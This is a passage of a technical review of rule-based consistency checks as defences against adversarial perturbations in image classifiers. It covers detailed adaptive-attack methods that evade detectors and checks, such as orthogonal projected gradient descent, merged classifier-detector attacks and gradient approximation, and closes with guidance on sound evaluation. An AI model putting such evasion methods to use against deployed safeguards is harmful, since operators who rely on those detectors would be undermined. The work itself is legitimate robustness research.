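Gürel and colleagues attacked KEMLP through two kinds of stand-in network because GrabCut and some other components have no gradient. The first kind had the main network's architecture and training data. The second was a single network trained to reproduce the whole KEMLP pipeline's answers on the training pictures. They computed perturbations against each stand-in and applied them to the real system. They call both attacks black-box, though the first attacker knows the main network's design.

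The table compares the three attacks on the ordinary network at a budget of 8.

| Model used to compute the attack | Main network alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| The main network itself | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| A copy of the main network | 67.98% | 79.53% |
| A copy of the whole pipeline | 60.52% | 76.18% |

The attack on a copy of the pipeline is the closest these experiments come to attacking the complete system, and KEMLP held up well against it. But the copy probably contained very little of what makes KEMLP different. KEMLP classifies about 98% of clean test pictures correctly, so its answers on the training pictures must be nearly the same as the true labels. A network trained to reproduce those answers is more or less another ordinary road-sign classifier. It has no border detector and no step that discards the inside of the sign, so its gradient gives an attacker little help in fooling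 either.

The results fit this explanation. Switching from a copy of the main network to a copy of the pipeline lowered the main network's score by 7.5 points and KEMLP's by only 3.4. If the second copy had captured the detectors' weaknesses, KEMLP's score would probably have dropped more.

Gürel and colleagues take the similar pattern across all three attacks as a sign that KEMLP's robustness doesn't come merely from gradient masking, where a system is vulnerable but its gradient doesn't help an attacker find the vulnerability. This argument is limited because none of the three attacks used the detectors' gradients, so masking in the detectors couldn't have affected them, and testing for it would require attacking the detectors.

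The black-box results also include a case where the detectors lowered accuracy. Under the attack on a copy of the pipeline at a budget of 32, a network adversarially trained at 16 scored 70.09% alone but 68.44% inside KEMLP. When the main network withstands an attack better than the detectors do, their votes can turn its right answers into wrong ones.

### Fog, snow and poor contrast

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular kind of change, and the benefit often doesn't carry over to other kinds. On pictures with altered contrast, the ordinary network scored 57.61%, and the network adversarially trained at a budget of 8 scored 31.97%. Adding KEMLP raised these scores to 72.43% and 66.69%, respectively. The best argument for KEMLP's design is that it can help against different kinds of perturbation, since its rules don't refer to any particular one.

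Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP with five further attacks that lie outside the usual ℓ∞ budgets. These add fog, snow or a striped texture to the picture, stretch it, or alter it as JPEG compression does. The attacker uses the main network's gradient to choose the most harmful version of each. Each attack ran at two strengths, and KEMLP removed 37% to 54% of the ordinary network's errors.

The same experiments also tested natural corruptions, which are not optimised to fool the network. Of 15 standard types, only fog, contrast and brightness lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 10 points.

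| Corruption | Ordinary network | In KEMLP | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 76.23% | 78.14% | 8% |
| Contrast | 57.61% | 72.43% | 35% |
| Brightness | 85.52% | 89.58% | 28% |

KEMLP helped in all three cases, but less than it did under attack. The most direct comparison is for fog, though it is rough because the two kinds of fog tested differ in several ways. When the attacker shaped the fog to fool the main network, KEMLP removed about 43% of the errors at both strengths. When the fog was natural, it removed 8%. A plausible reason for the gap is that natural fog hides the border and the digits from the detectors just as it hides the sign from the main network, while an attack on the main network affects the detectors less.

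So KEMLP's large gains under attack depend partly on which models the attacker targets. An attack that harmed all the models equally would presumably have an effect more like that of natural fog, and a deliberate attack on the detectors could do more damage.

### Correcting explanations instead of labels

KEMLP uses the other outputs to check the main label. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), by Li, Zhou and colleagues, does the reverse and uses the class to check the other outputs. Their system, AGAIN, predicts human-readable concepts such as "wings" or "fur" and then predicts a class from them, so the concepts serve as an explanation of the class. The attacks it studies change the concepts but not the class, so that, for example, the explanation for the label "dog" includes wings and plumage.

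AGAIN checks the concepts against rules that say which concepts and classes must occur together and which exclude each other. Each rule i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the probability of a set of concepts, given the class, is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies).

The system accepts an explanation if this probability exceeds a fraction s of the highest probability that any set of concepts could reach. If some set satisfies every rule, this means that the total weight of the broken rules must be less than ln(1/s). With s = 0.5, the limit is about 0.69, so the system tolerates one broken rule with a weight of 0.6 but not two. This is a violation score with a threshold, and Li and colleagues need the tolerance because even explanations of clean inputs rarely satisfy every rule.

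When an explanation fails, AGAIN switches concepts on or off to make it fit the rules better. Li and colleagues report that, under perturbations not used in training, AGAIN produced more comprehensible explanations than rival methods on bird photographs, hospital records and synthetic pictures of digits.

The repair depends on the perturbation leaving the predicted class unchanged. If an attacker makes the system label a picture of a dog as a bird while some of the dog's concepts remain, the rules conflict with those concepts, and the repair would tend to remove "fur" and add "wings". The output would then be consistent but wrong, with a convincing explanation. AGAIN may be useful against someone who attacks only explanations, but its results are not evidence that rules protect the class label.

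### Rules about whole scenes

The rules so far describe single objects. *LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) also uses the rest of the scene. It learns logical rules from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "person on horse". It adds everyday knowledge from ConceptNet, a public database, and alerts the user when the vision model's output breaks the rules. Because the system learns its rules from data but writes them as logic, it falls between a rule check and a context check.

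Mumuni and Mumuni illustrate LOGICDEF with a train that carries an adversarial patch. The patch makes a classifier label the train a cat, and LOGICDEF infers from the surroundings that the object must be a train. The attacker has changed only one object's label, so if the model still recognises a platform and rails, the false label conflicts with them. The surroundings would help much less if the attacker chose a label that fits them, such as "bus" for a lorry on a motorway.

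Scene rules could be worth having even if they stop only attackers who are unaware of them, provided most real attackers are unaware. Mumuni and Mumuni argue that to evade a check on which objects occur together, an attacker must know the distribution of the target's data and what the defender counts as a plausible context. Since this knowledge is hard to get in practice, they conclude that such checks can be a potent defence in many real situations.

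How convincing this is depends on how easily an outsider can guess the rules. An outsider may struggle to guess thousands of regularities that a system has learned from private data. But anyone can look up the shape of a stop sign, and Gürel and colleagues have published KEMLP's code. Good rules are usually common knowledge, which is why developers are confident that they are true. An attacker who suspects that a system checks road signs against rules could make a fair guess at most of them without access to the system.

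### Rules used only in training

*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) uses rules to train a network to resist attacks. It gives each of the 43 sign types in GTSRB a list of attributes. A stop sign, for instance, is red and octagonal, has a white border and the word STOP, and belongs to the priority category.

A single network turns each picture into 512 numbers. One output head, a small final part of the network, uses these numbers to predict the type of sign, and other heads use the same numbers to predict attributes such as shape, colour and icon. During training, a penalty applies when the network is confident of a sign type but not of the attributes that the type requires. For one rule of the form "A implies B", the degree of truth is

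T = min(1, p_B / p_A),

where p_A and p_B are the network's confidence in A and B, and the penalty is −log T. If the network gives "stop sign" 0.9 and "octagon" 0.1, T is 0.11 and the penalty is about 2.2. If it gives "octagon" 0.9 or more, the penalty is zero.

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues found that separate penalties for each attribute had little effect on robustness, so they combined them by replacing p_B with the product of the confidences in all the required attributes. Each confidence is raised to a power that grows when the network is doing badly on that attribute. If the confidence in "stop sign" is 0.9, the confidences in its three attributes are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all the powers are 1, then T is 0.09, so a single missing attribute is enough to cause a large penalty. A further penalty encourages the network to spread its confidence over signs with the same attributes, such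 as the different speed limits, so that its mistakes are more reasonable.

The tests used two attacks, both with a budget of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and usually does more damage. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues trained each network from scratch for only 10 epochs, or passes through the training pictures.

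| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| FGSM pictures only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM and clean pictures | 96.40% | 46.70% | 34.10% |
| FGSM and clean pictures, with rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| PGD pictures only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD and clean pictures | 7.00% | 44.3% | 39.70% |
| PGD and clean pictures, with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

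Adding the rules without adversarial training made the network slightly more accurate under FGSM but 5.6 points less accurate under PGD. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that "symbolic logic alone is not enough". Their main claim is about combining the rules with adversarial training, which raised accuracy from 45.0% to 63.10% under FGSM and from 38.65% to 56.00% under PGD, compared with adversarial training alone.

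The gain of 17.35 points is measured against a baseline that can't be right. The network trained on PGD pictures scored 4.5% on clean pictures and 38.65% on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and this network's true robust accuracy is at most 4.5%. Blind guessing among 43 types would get about 2%. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong perturbations distorted the network's representation of clean pictures. But adversarial training doesn't normally have this effect on road signs. The comparable network of Gürel and colleagues still classified 93.72% of clean pictures correctly, though on an easier set of 12 types. The baseline looks like a failed training run or a measurement error, so comparing with it doesn't show what the rules contribute.

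The networks trained with FGSM have good clean accuracy and allow a better comparison. NeuroShield trains on clean and attacked pictures together, so it should be compared with the baseline that does the same. Relative to that baseline, the rules added 16.4 points under FGSM but only 8.6 under PGD, the stronger attack. The 8.6-point gain would still be worthwhile if it held under stronger attacks.

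That is hard to judge because Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues don't state which loss their test attacks maximised or how many steps PGD took, and they report no results for a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. The choice of attack matters for these networks. A version of NeuroShield trained with FGSM at a budget of 0.5, where 1 is the full pixel range, scored 74% under FGSM and 25% under PGD. The gap suggests that the network had mostly learned to withstand single-step attacks.

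An attack that ignores the rules is a fair test of NeuroShield as evaluated, though not of KEMLP, and the attacks tested may still be too weak. NeuroShield's finished network reports a sign type and rejects nothing, so an attacker needs only to change the type. An attack that ignores the rules would no longer be a fair test if an operator used the attribute heads to flag contradictions, as Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest is possible, because the attacker would then have to change the attributes too. All the heads depend on the same 512 numbers, though, and training makes the type and attributes change together, which can cause a check to miss the attack.

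The experiment lacks a network that learns the same attributes without the rules, so the gains could come mostly from learning about shapes and colours rather than from logic. A transformer-based defence with no rules, which Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues quote from earlier work, reached 59.4% under PGD, compared with 56.00% for NeuroShield. That defence trained for 100 epochs and used extra data augmentation, and its developers ran their own attacks, so the ranking could change under equal conditions.

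### Searching for outputs that break the rules

NeuroShield trains on perturbations that change the type of sign. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, a short position paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for perturbations that make a network contradict itself, then using them to retrain the network or to monitor it in operation. They plan experiments on handwritten digits, road signs and everyday photographs but have not yet run them.

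Their example is the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. To test it on a network that outputs only "stop sign", they would attach small linear classifiers to its inner layers and train them to recognise "red" and "octagonal" from a modest number of labelled pictures. A T-norm turns the rule into a number, and a standard attack method then looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the rule false, so that the classifiers still detect "red" and "octagonal" but the network does not output "stop sign".

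An attacker who wants to evade a rule check needs perturbations that keep the rule satisfied. For example, the attacker can hide a stop sign and also make the network miss "red" or "octagonal", so that the rule's premise is false and the rule still holds. The proposed search skips these perturbations. Dankworth and Schwalbe see the narrower search as an advantage because it should yield fewer and more informative examples for retraining. But even if retraining removed every contradiction, errors that satisfy the rule would remain.

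Their reasoning also raises doubt about how well rule checks work against attackers who don't know the rules. They suspect that ordinary attacks often succeed by suppressing the simpler concepts the label depends on, so that the network misses a stop sign because it no longer detects the colour red. They also expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them. If so, these attackers would often satisfy the rules by accident, at least when the label and the concepts come from the same network.

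This would be easy to measure by running a standard attack on a network with attribute outputs and counting how many of the successful perturbations break a rule. NeuroShield's attribute heads would allow that count, but Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report accuracy only for the type of sign.

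## How adaptive attacks broke other defences

Most published defences against adversarial perturbations are not rule checks, and researchers have attacked many of them with full knowledge of how they work. Four re-evaluations between 2017 and 2021 covered 36 defences and at least partly bypassed 34 of them. None of the 36 tested predictions against written logical rules, but a few compared predictions with one another. One of these, built on error-correcting output codes, closely resembles a rule check.

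### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial perturbations. Some detectors were second networks trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal features, or checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same after blurring or random changes to the network.

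Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They used a stronger attack than many of the developers had used, and six of the detectors did much worse than reported. One detector that caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10 caught 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

They then gave the attacker full knowledge. Their main method treats the classifier and the detector as one network with an extra class, "attacked". Suppose the classifier gives class i the score Zᵢ, and the detector's score D is positive when it flags the input. The extra class gets the score

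(D + 1) × max Zᵢ.

As long as the largest Zᵢ is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the input. The attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack on the combined network, aiming for any wrong class other than the extra one. If that class scores highest, the detector has not flagged the input.

On handwritten digits, this attack always beat a detector that had caught 98% of attacks not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner measured how large the perturbations had to be, without setting a budget. The average ℓ2 size was 2.05 against the classifier alone and 2.31 against the classifier with its detector. These averages roughly estimate r, the distance to the nearest wrong output, and R, the distance to the nearest wrong output that also passes the check. The detector therefore helped only within a narrow range of budgets.

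The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and flagged images when the network's answers varied. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took perturbations about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. In a gray-box test, the attacker trained a copy of one defended network on separate data and computed perturbations against the copy. These perturbations fooled the real system 98% of the time. Their average size was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended network.

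### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine papers claiming white-box robustness without a proof that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design leaves the attacker with a missing, random or useless gradient. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

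One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and 80% when combined with adversarial training.

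The new attack ran the real encoding to get the network's answer but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it for many steps still makes the network give wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination.

Rule checks can also contain steps that have no gradient, such as GrabCut in KEMLP. Gürel and colleagues attacked stand-in networks, whereas an attack using a smooth approximation would keep the actual detectors and replace only those steps.

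### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether this had made the developers' claims reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and found stronger attacks on every one.

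One of the thirteen defences is a consistency check for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and flags the recording if the result differs from the start of the full transcript. The developers had tried almost the right attack, but the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. This indicated a mistake, because an attacker who can replace the whole recording should always succeed.

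Tramèr and colleagues chose a false phrase in advance. They perturbed the recording so that the recogniser would transcribe all of it as that phrase and its first part as the beginning of the phrase. The two aims would have conflicted if they had instead matched the first part to the current full transcript at each step. Their attack produced the false phrase and passed the check every time. The median perturbation was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the check.

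An attacker can approach a rule check the same way, by first choosing one consistent wrong output and then pushing every score towards it.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who has two goals usually adds them together. Let L be low when the network predicts the class the attacker wants, and let g be the detector's score, with negative values accepted. For a rule check, g would be V − τ, the violation score minus the threshold. The usual attack minimises

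L + λg,

where λ sets the relative importance of the two goals. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, show how this can fail. With a poor λ, the attack may spend its budget on passing the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still gives the right answer. A λ that works at the start of a search may also be wrong by the end.

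Their first remedy works on one goal at a time. If the network doesn't yet predict the target class, the attacker takes a step that lowers L. Otherwise, the attacker takes a step that lowers g. Their second remedy also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. When working on L, for instance, the attacker follows

∇L − (∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖²)∇g,

which is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step barely changes g.

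Bryniarski and colleagues tried this on four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table shows how often the better of the two methods reached a randomly chosen wrong class without being flagged. The budgets are ℓ∞ limits on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255.

| What the detector examines | Developers' result, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 | Same, with half of clean pictures rejected |
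|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of planted "honeypot" patterns | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Activity inside the classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Disagreement between two networks | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The first two columns of new results use a threshold that rejects 5% of clean pictures. The last column uses a threshold so strict that the system would be almost unusable, yet most attacks still succeed.

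The third detector most resembles a rule check with an auxiliary model. It runs a second network on a transformed version of the picture and flags the input if the two networks' predictions differ too much. Despite the transformation, a single perturbation made both networks agree on a wrong answer. An octagon detector does a different job from the main network, so it may be harder to make its output consistent with the main network's wrong answer, but that needs testing.

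Adding more detectors may not help either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports that combinations of weak defences, when attacked, were not much stronger than their individual parts.

### What 34 out of 36 means

The four re-evaluations don't show how often defences fail in general. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest detectors. Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each idea they wanted to illustrate, and Bryniarski and colleagues looked for strong detectors that were still unbroken. The nine papers from ICLR 2018 are the closest to a full sample, but they cover only one conference in one year. Nicholas Carlini co-authored all four studies. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail may also be less likely to publish.

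The individual results are more reliable than the count of broken defences. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked replied and confirmed the findings. But "broken" covers a wide range of outcomes. Several defences fell to about 0% accuracy, while one built from adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37%.

Developers often overestimated their own defences even after trying to break them, and this is the finding most relevant to rule checks. KEMLP faced an easier test than the one most of the thirteen defences had already passed, because nearly all the attacks on it ignored its rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same problem in language models, where stronger adaptive attacks bypass recent defences.

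### Error-correcting output codes

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class. For an image of a truck, the ideal output is 1 for "truck" and 0 for every other class. An error-correcting output code instead gives each class a string of bits called a codeword. The classifier learns to predict these bits, then chooses the class whose codeword best matches its predictions.

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed this as a way to resist attacks. One of their codes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 has 16 bits, and any two codewords differ in eight of them. With ordinary outputs, the ideal answers for two classes differ in only two places. A result from coding theory, Plotkin's bound, limits the smallest difference d between M codewords of N bits:

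d ≤ ⌊(N/2) × M/(M − 1)⌋.

For ten codewords of 16 bits, the limit is 8, so the code is as widely spaced as possible.

Valid codewords correspond to the consistent outputs of a rule check. The four motorbike rules allowed 4 of the 16 possible outputs. The code is much stricter, allowing 10 of 65,536, so a wrong output chosen at random would almost never be a valid codeword.

There was good reason to expect the code to work, since codewords that differ in eight places let the system correct any three wrong bits. Verma and Swami also divided the bits among separate networks that shared no parameters, so that errors in different bits would be less likely to occur together. They argued that if a network is equally sensitive to its input with or without the code, an attacker who has to change the outputs more must also change the picture more.

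The tests also looked convincing. Verma and Swami used standard attacks with full access to the networks and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Athalye and his co-authors had measured 47% for adversarial training at the same budget. The review summary published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, describes the results as "very promising".

Error-correcting codes are designed for random noise. Verma and Swami acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial perturbations are not random, but expect the analogy to be useful anyway. An attacker who knows the codewords can pick a false one and push the bits towards it. If the true and false codewords differ in eight bits, changing five of them is enough to make the false one the closer match. The sensitivity argument implies that the attacker needs a larger perturbation, but the perturbation that fools an ordinary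 network is so small that a much larger one may still be within the allowed size.

Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the system was still nearly 40% accurate at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker change every pixel by half its range, enough to turn any picture into the same plain grey. The system can give only one answer for the grey picture, so its true accuracy with ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Verma and Swami had taken the falling accuracy at large budgets as evidence that the gradient was sound.

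The system mapped each network's output to the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and converted the results to probabilities. The standard attack then took another logarithm. This sequence of operations was numerically unstable, so the gradient was unreliable.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm when computing the attack, and replaced the loss with one based on the margin between classes. Accuracy dropped below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any step of the search. This brought accuracy below 5%.

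So neither a very strict set of valid outputs nor separate networks for different bits protected the system once the attack had a usable gradient. This doesn't settle whether rule checks work, because Verma and Swami's system corrects its outputs and never rejects an input. Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise for the reader a version that accepts a picture only if every bit matches a codeword. That version would effectively be a rule check, and would probably make attacks somewhat harder but cause more false rejections. The outputs in a rule check also stand for visible things such as wheels, which might be harder to fake than the arbitrary bits of a code.

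Researchers have continued to work on such codes. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy than Verma and Swami's system on attacked CIFAR-10 images. But it tested with well-known attacks, and tests of this kind had overstated the earlier system's accuracy by more than 50 points. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) is a second critique. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes a new way of learning the codes as a defence.

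### How evaluations go wrong

Developers sometimes test a defence by attacking only part of the system. One defence among the thirteen blends each picture with several others before classifying it. Its accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the blending and about 57% against the developers' adaptive attack, which averaged perturbations that had each failed. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network scored without blending.

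A badly chosen loss can make a defence look strong even if the attack runs perfectly. Another of the thirteen defences has a separate detector for each class and rejects a picture unless the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, but that detector might not be the one for the predicted class. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

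An attacker can easily make a similar mistake with rule checks by only lowering the violation score. The true labels satisfy the rules, so this may push the picture back towards the right answer. The attacker needs a loss that favours a particular false output, including all its supporting labels.

Many attacks also stop too early. One defence, which combines several deliberately different networks, had 48.4% accuracy in its developers' tests, which used attacks of ten steps. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per picture brought it to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack brought it to 5%, and then to 0% after several repeats.

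Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that robustness tests still often use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computing. They built a benchmark that ranks attack implementations under the same conditions, which helps developers choose a good one. But a standard attack still needs adapting before it can test a rule check. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack, for example, can't be applied directly to systems that reject inputs.

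### A sound test of a rule check

A convincing test would include the following:

1. The developer fixes the networks, rules and threshold before the attack begins, and states the perturbation budget. The attacker knows all of them, including every auxiliary model.
2. For each wrong class, the attacker chooses complete sets of labels that satisfy the rules and pushes all the scores towards them. The attacker also tries switching off the premises of rules.
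3. The attack handles the wrong answer and the violation score as separate goals, or tries many values of λ. It uses smooth approximations for steps that have no gradient and averages over any randomness.
4. The attacker adds steps and random starts until they stop helping, and tries at least one attack of a different kind.
5. The developer checks for signs of a faulty attack. Success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. An attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that doesn't, and an attack that targets the check should do better than one that ignores it.
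6. The results give the false rejection rate and state how rejected attacks are counted. They also compare the system with the same networks without the rules, and with adversarial training alone.

Passing such a test would mean that capable people had looked for consistent wrong outputs and found few.

### What has held up better

Adversarial training is the best-tested empirical defence. It was one of two ICLR 2018 defences whose claims Athalye and his co-authors could not reduce, and the leading RobustBench entry of April 2026 also uses it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it has limited transfer, lowers clean accuracy and scales poorly to large models.

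Randomised smoothing also survives adaptive attacks because it comes with a proof. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture, takes the most common answer, and guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size would change that answer. But the guarantee usually doesn't cover all perturbations too small for people to see, and classifying so many copies is slow.

Adding another defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone had about 50%. Adversarial training combined with a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture had 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone. In both cases, the developers had trained the network on attacks that were too weak against the combined system. A developer who adds rules to adversarial training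 could make the same mistake by training on perturbations generated without regard to the rules and relying on the check to catch the others.

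## Experiments in which the attacker knows the rules

Melacci and colleagues tested one rule check against two attackers, one who knew nothing about the rules and one who knew the rules, the threshold and every parameter of the network. One of their checked networks correctly classified or rejected 88.9% of the animal photographs altered by the uninformed attacker and 39.3% of those altered by the informed attacker.

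### The pictures, the rules and the networks

The ANIMALS dataset contains photographs of albatrosses, cheetahs, giraffes, ostriches, penguins, tigers and zebras. The network also predicts 26 attributes, such as "bird", "hoofs" and "good flier". Sixteen rules link attributes to each other or to the animals, such as the rule that a bird that is a good flier is an albatross. Two more rules require exactly one animal and at least one attribute for each photograph.

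An attacker who knows these rules has many ways to satisfy them, because they lead from attributes to animals and never back. They require a tawny carnivore with dark spots to be labelled a cheetah, for example, but allow a cheetah that isn't labelled a carnivore. An output of only "ostrich" and "white" satisfies all 18 rules. To make the network classify an albatross as an ostrich, an attacker has to lower "albatross", raise "ostrich" and lower "good flier" so that the albatross rule no longer applies. The attacker doesn't have to raise "long legs" or "long neck".

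The rules for CIFAR-100 run in both directions, since each main class implies its broader group and each group implies at least one of its five members. The rules for PASCAL-Part, which has 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part, also run in both directions. A PASCAL-Part picture can contain several objects, so Melacci and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels.

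All the networks build on ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on a large collection of photographs. In the simpler version, Melacci and colleagues trained only a new final layer. In the better-tuned version, they also adjusted the last convolutional layer. They trained each version with and without the rules, then ran each resulting network with and without the check, set to reject 10% of clean pictures.

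### Adding the violation score to the attack

When a network can give a picture several labels, an attacker can choose which ones to change. The attack by Melacci and colleagues picks the easiest. Let p be the true label with the lowest score and n the false label with the highest, and let z_p and z_n be the network's raw outputs for them, before it converts them to scores between 0 and 1. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

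max(z_p, −κ) − min(z_n, κ) + αV, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first two terms shrink as the true label's output falls and the false label's output rises. The constant κ stops the attack from pushing either output further once it is clearly wrong, so the attack can move on to other labels. V is the violation score, and α controls how much weight the attack gives it.

The informed attacker computes the perturbation on the target network in 50 gradient steps, with α set to 0.1 for the animals and 1 for PASCAL-Part. The uninformed attacker sets α to zero and uses a substitute network with the same architecture but different training data, so it lacks both the rules and the target network's parameters.

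With a budget of 1, both the uninformed and the informed attack make the network classify a photograph of an albatross as an ostrich, using perturbations that people can barely see. In the uninformed attack, the violation score climbs above the threshold and stays there, so the system rejects the picture. In the informed attack, the score also climbs while the label is changing, but the attack then brings it back below the threshold, and the system accepts the wrong label.

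The informed attack could be stronger. Melacci and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the one that minimised the whole expression. This favours small values, because V is never negative, so a smaller α reduces the total. An attacker would choose the α that produced the most accepted errors. The attack also adds its goals together, which Bryniarski and colleagues showed can waste much of the budget.

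### Accuracy with and without knowledge of the rules

The table shows the accuracy of the better-tuned network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the animal dataset and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. When the network uses a consistency check, a rejection counts as correct on attacked images and as an error on clean ones.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, no rules | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
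| Animals, rules in training only | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| Animals, rule check only | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| Animals, both | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100, no rules | 59.4% | 48.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training only | 60.0% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100, rule check only | 57.4% | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 56.7% | 60.2% | 37.6% |

On the animal photographs, training on the rules added 6.1 points against the informed attacker, checking them added 13.7, and doing both added 35.1. So the rules can still help when the attacker knows them. But part of the gain may come from pictures that the check would have rejected even without an attack, since the check also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5.9 points.

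On CIFAR-100, doing both added only 8.6 points. In the images that fooled the network, Melacci and colleagues often found high scores for both the false class and its broader group. These outputs were strongly linked, so even attacks that ignored the rules often satisfied them. Dankworth and Schwalbe suspected that this would happen when one network produces all the labels.

The check also helped on PASCAL-Part, but it worked better on networks trained without the rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts such as a saddle or a beak. A network that often misidentifies parts learns less from rules about them.

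### How much larger the perturbation must be

Melacci and colleagues conclude that an informed attacker can bypass the check but needs a larger perturbation. They varied the perturbation budget from 0 to 1 on the animals dataset, from 0 to 0.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 0 to 2 on PASCAL-Part. On the animals dataset, the informed attacker needed a larger perturbation to do the same damage to a network trained on the rules as to an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, this was true only at small budgets. With a large enough budget, the attack always evaded the check.

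They don't give a number for the increase, but the results at a budget of 0.5 roughly show how many pictures it affects. On the animal network trained on the rules, adding the check raised accuracy under the informed attack from 31.7% to 60.7%. For about 29% of the pictures, the attack could fool the network within the budget but could not also get past the check. It is unclear how much larger a budget the attack would have needed for those pictures. For other detectors, Carlini and Wagner measured increases ranging from 13% to about fivefold.

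The CIFAR-100 budget is also far smaller than usual. An ℓ2 change of 0.03, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, changes each value by about a seventh of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.7, more than fifty times as large. The modest protection on CIFAR-100 therefore applies to perturbations much weaker than those used to test most defences.

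### Attackers who know the network but not the rules

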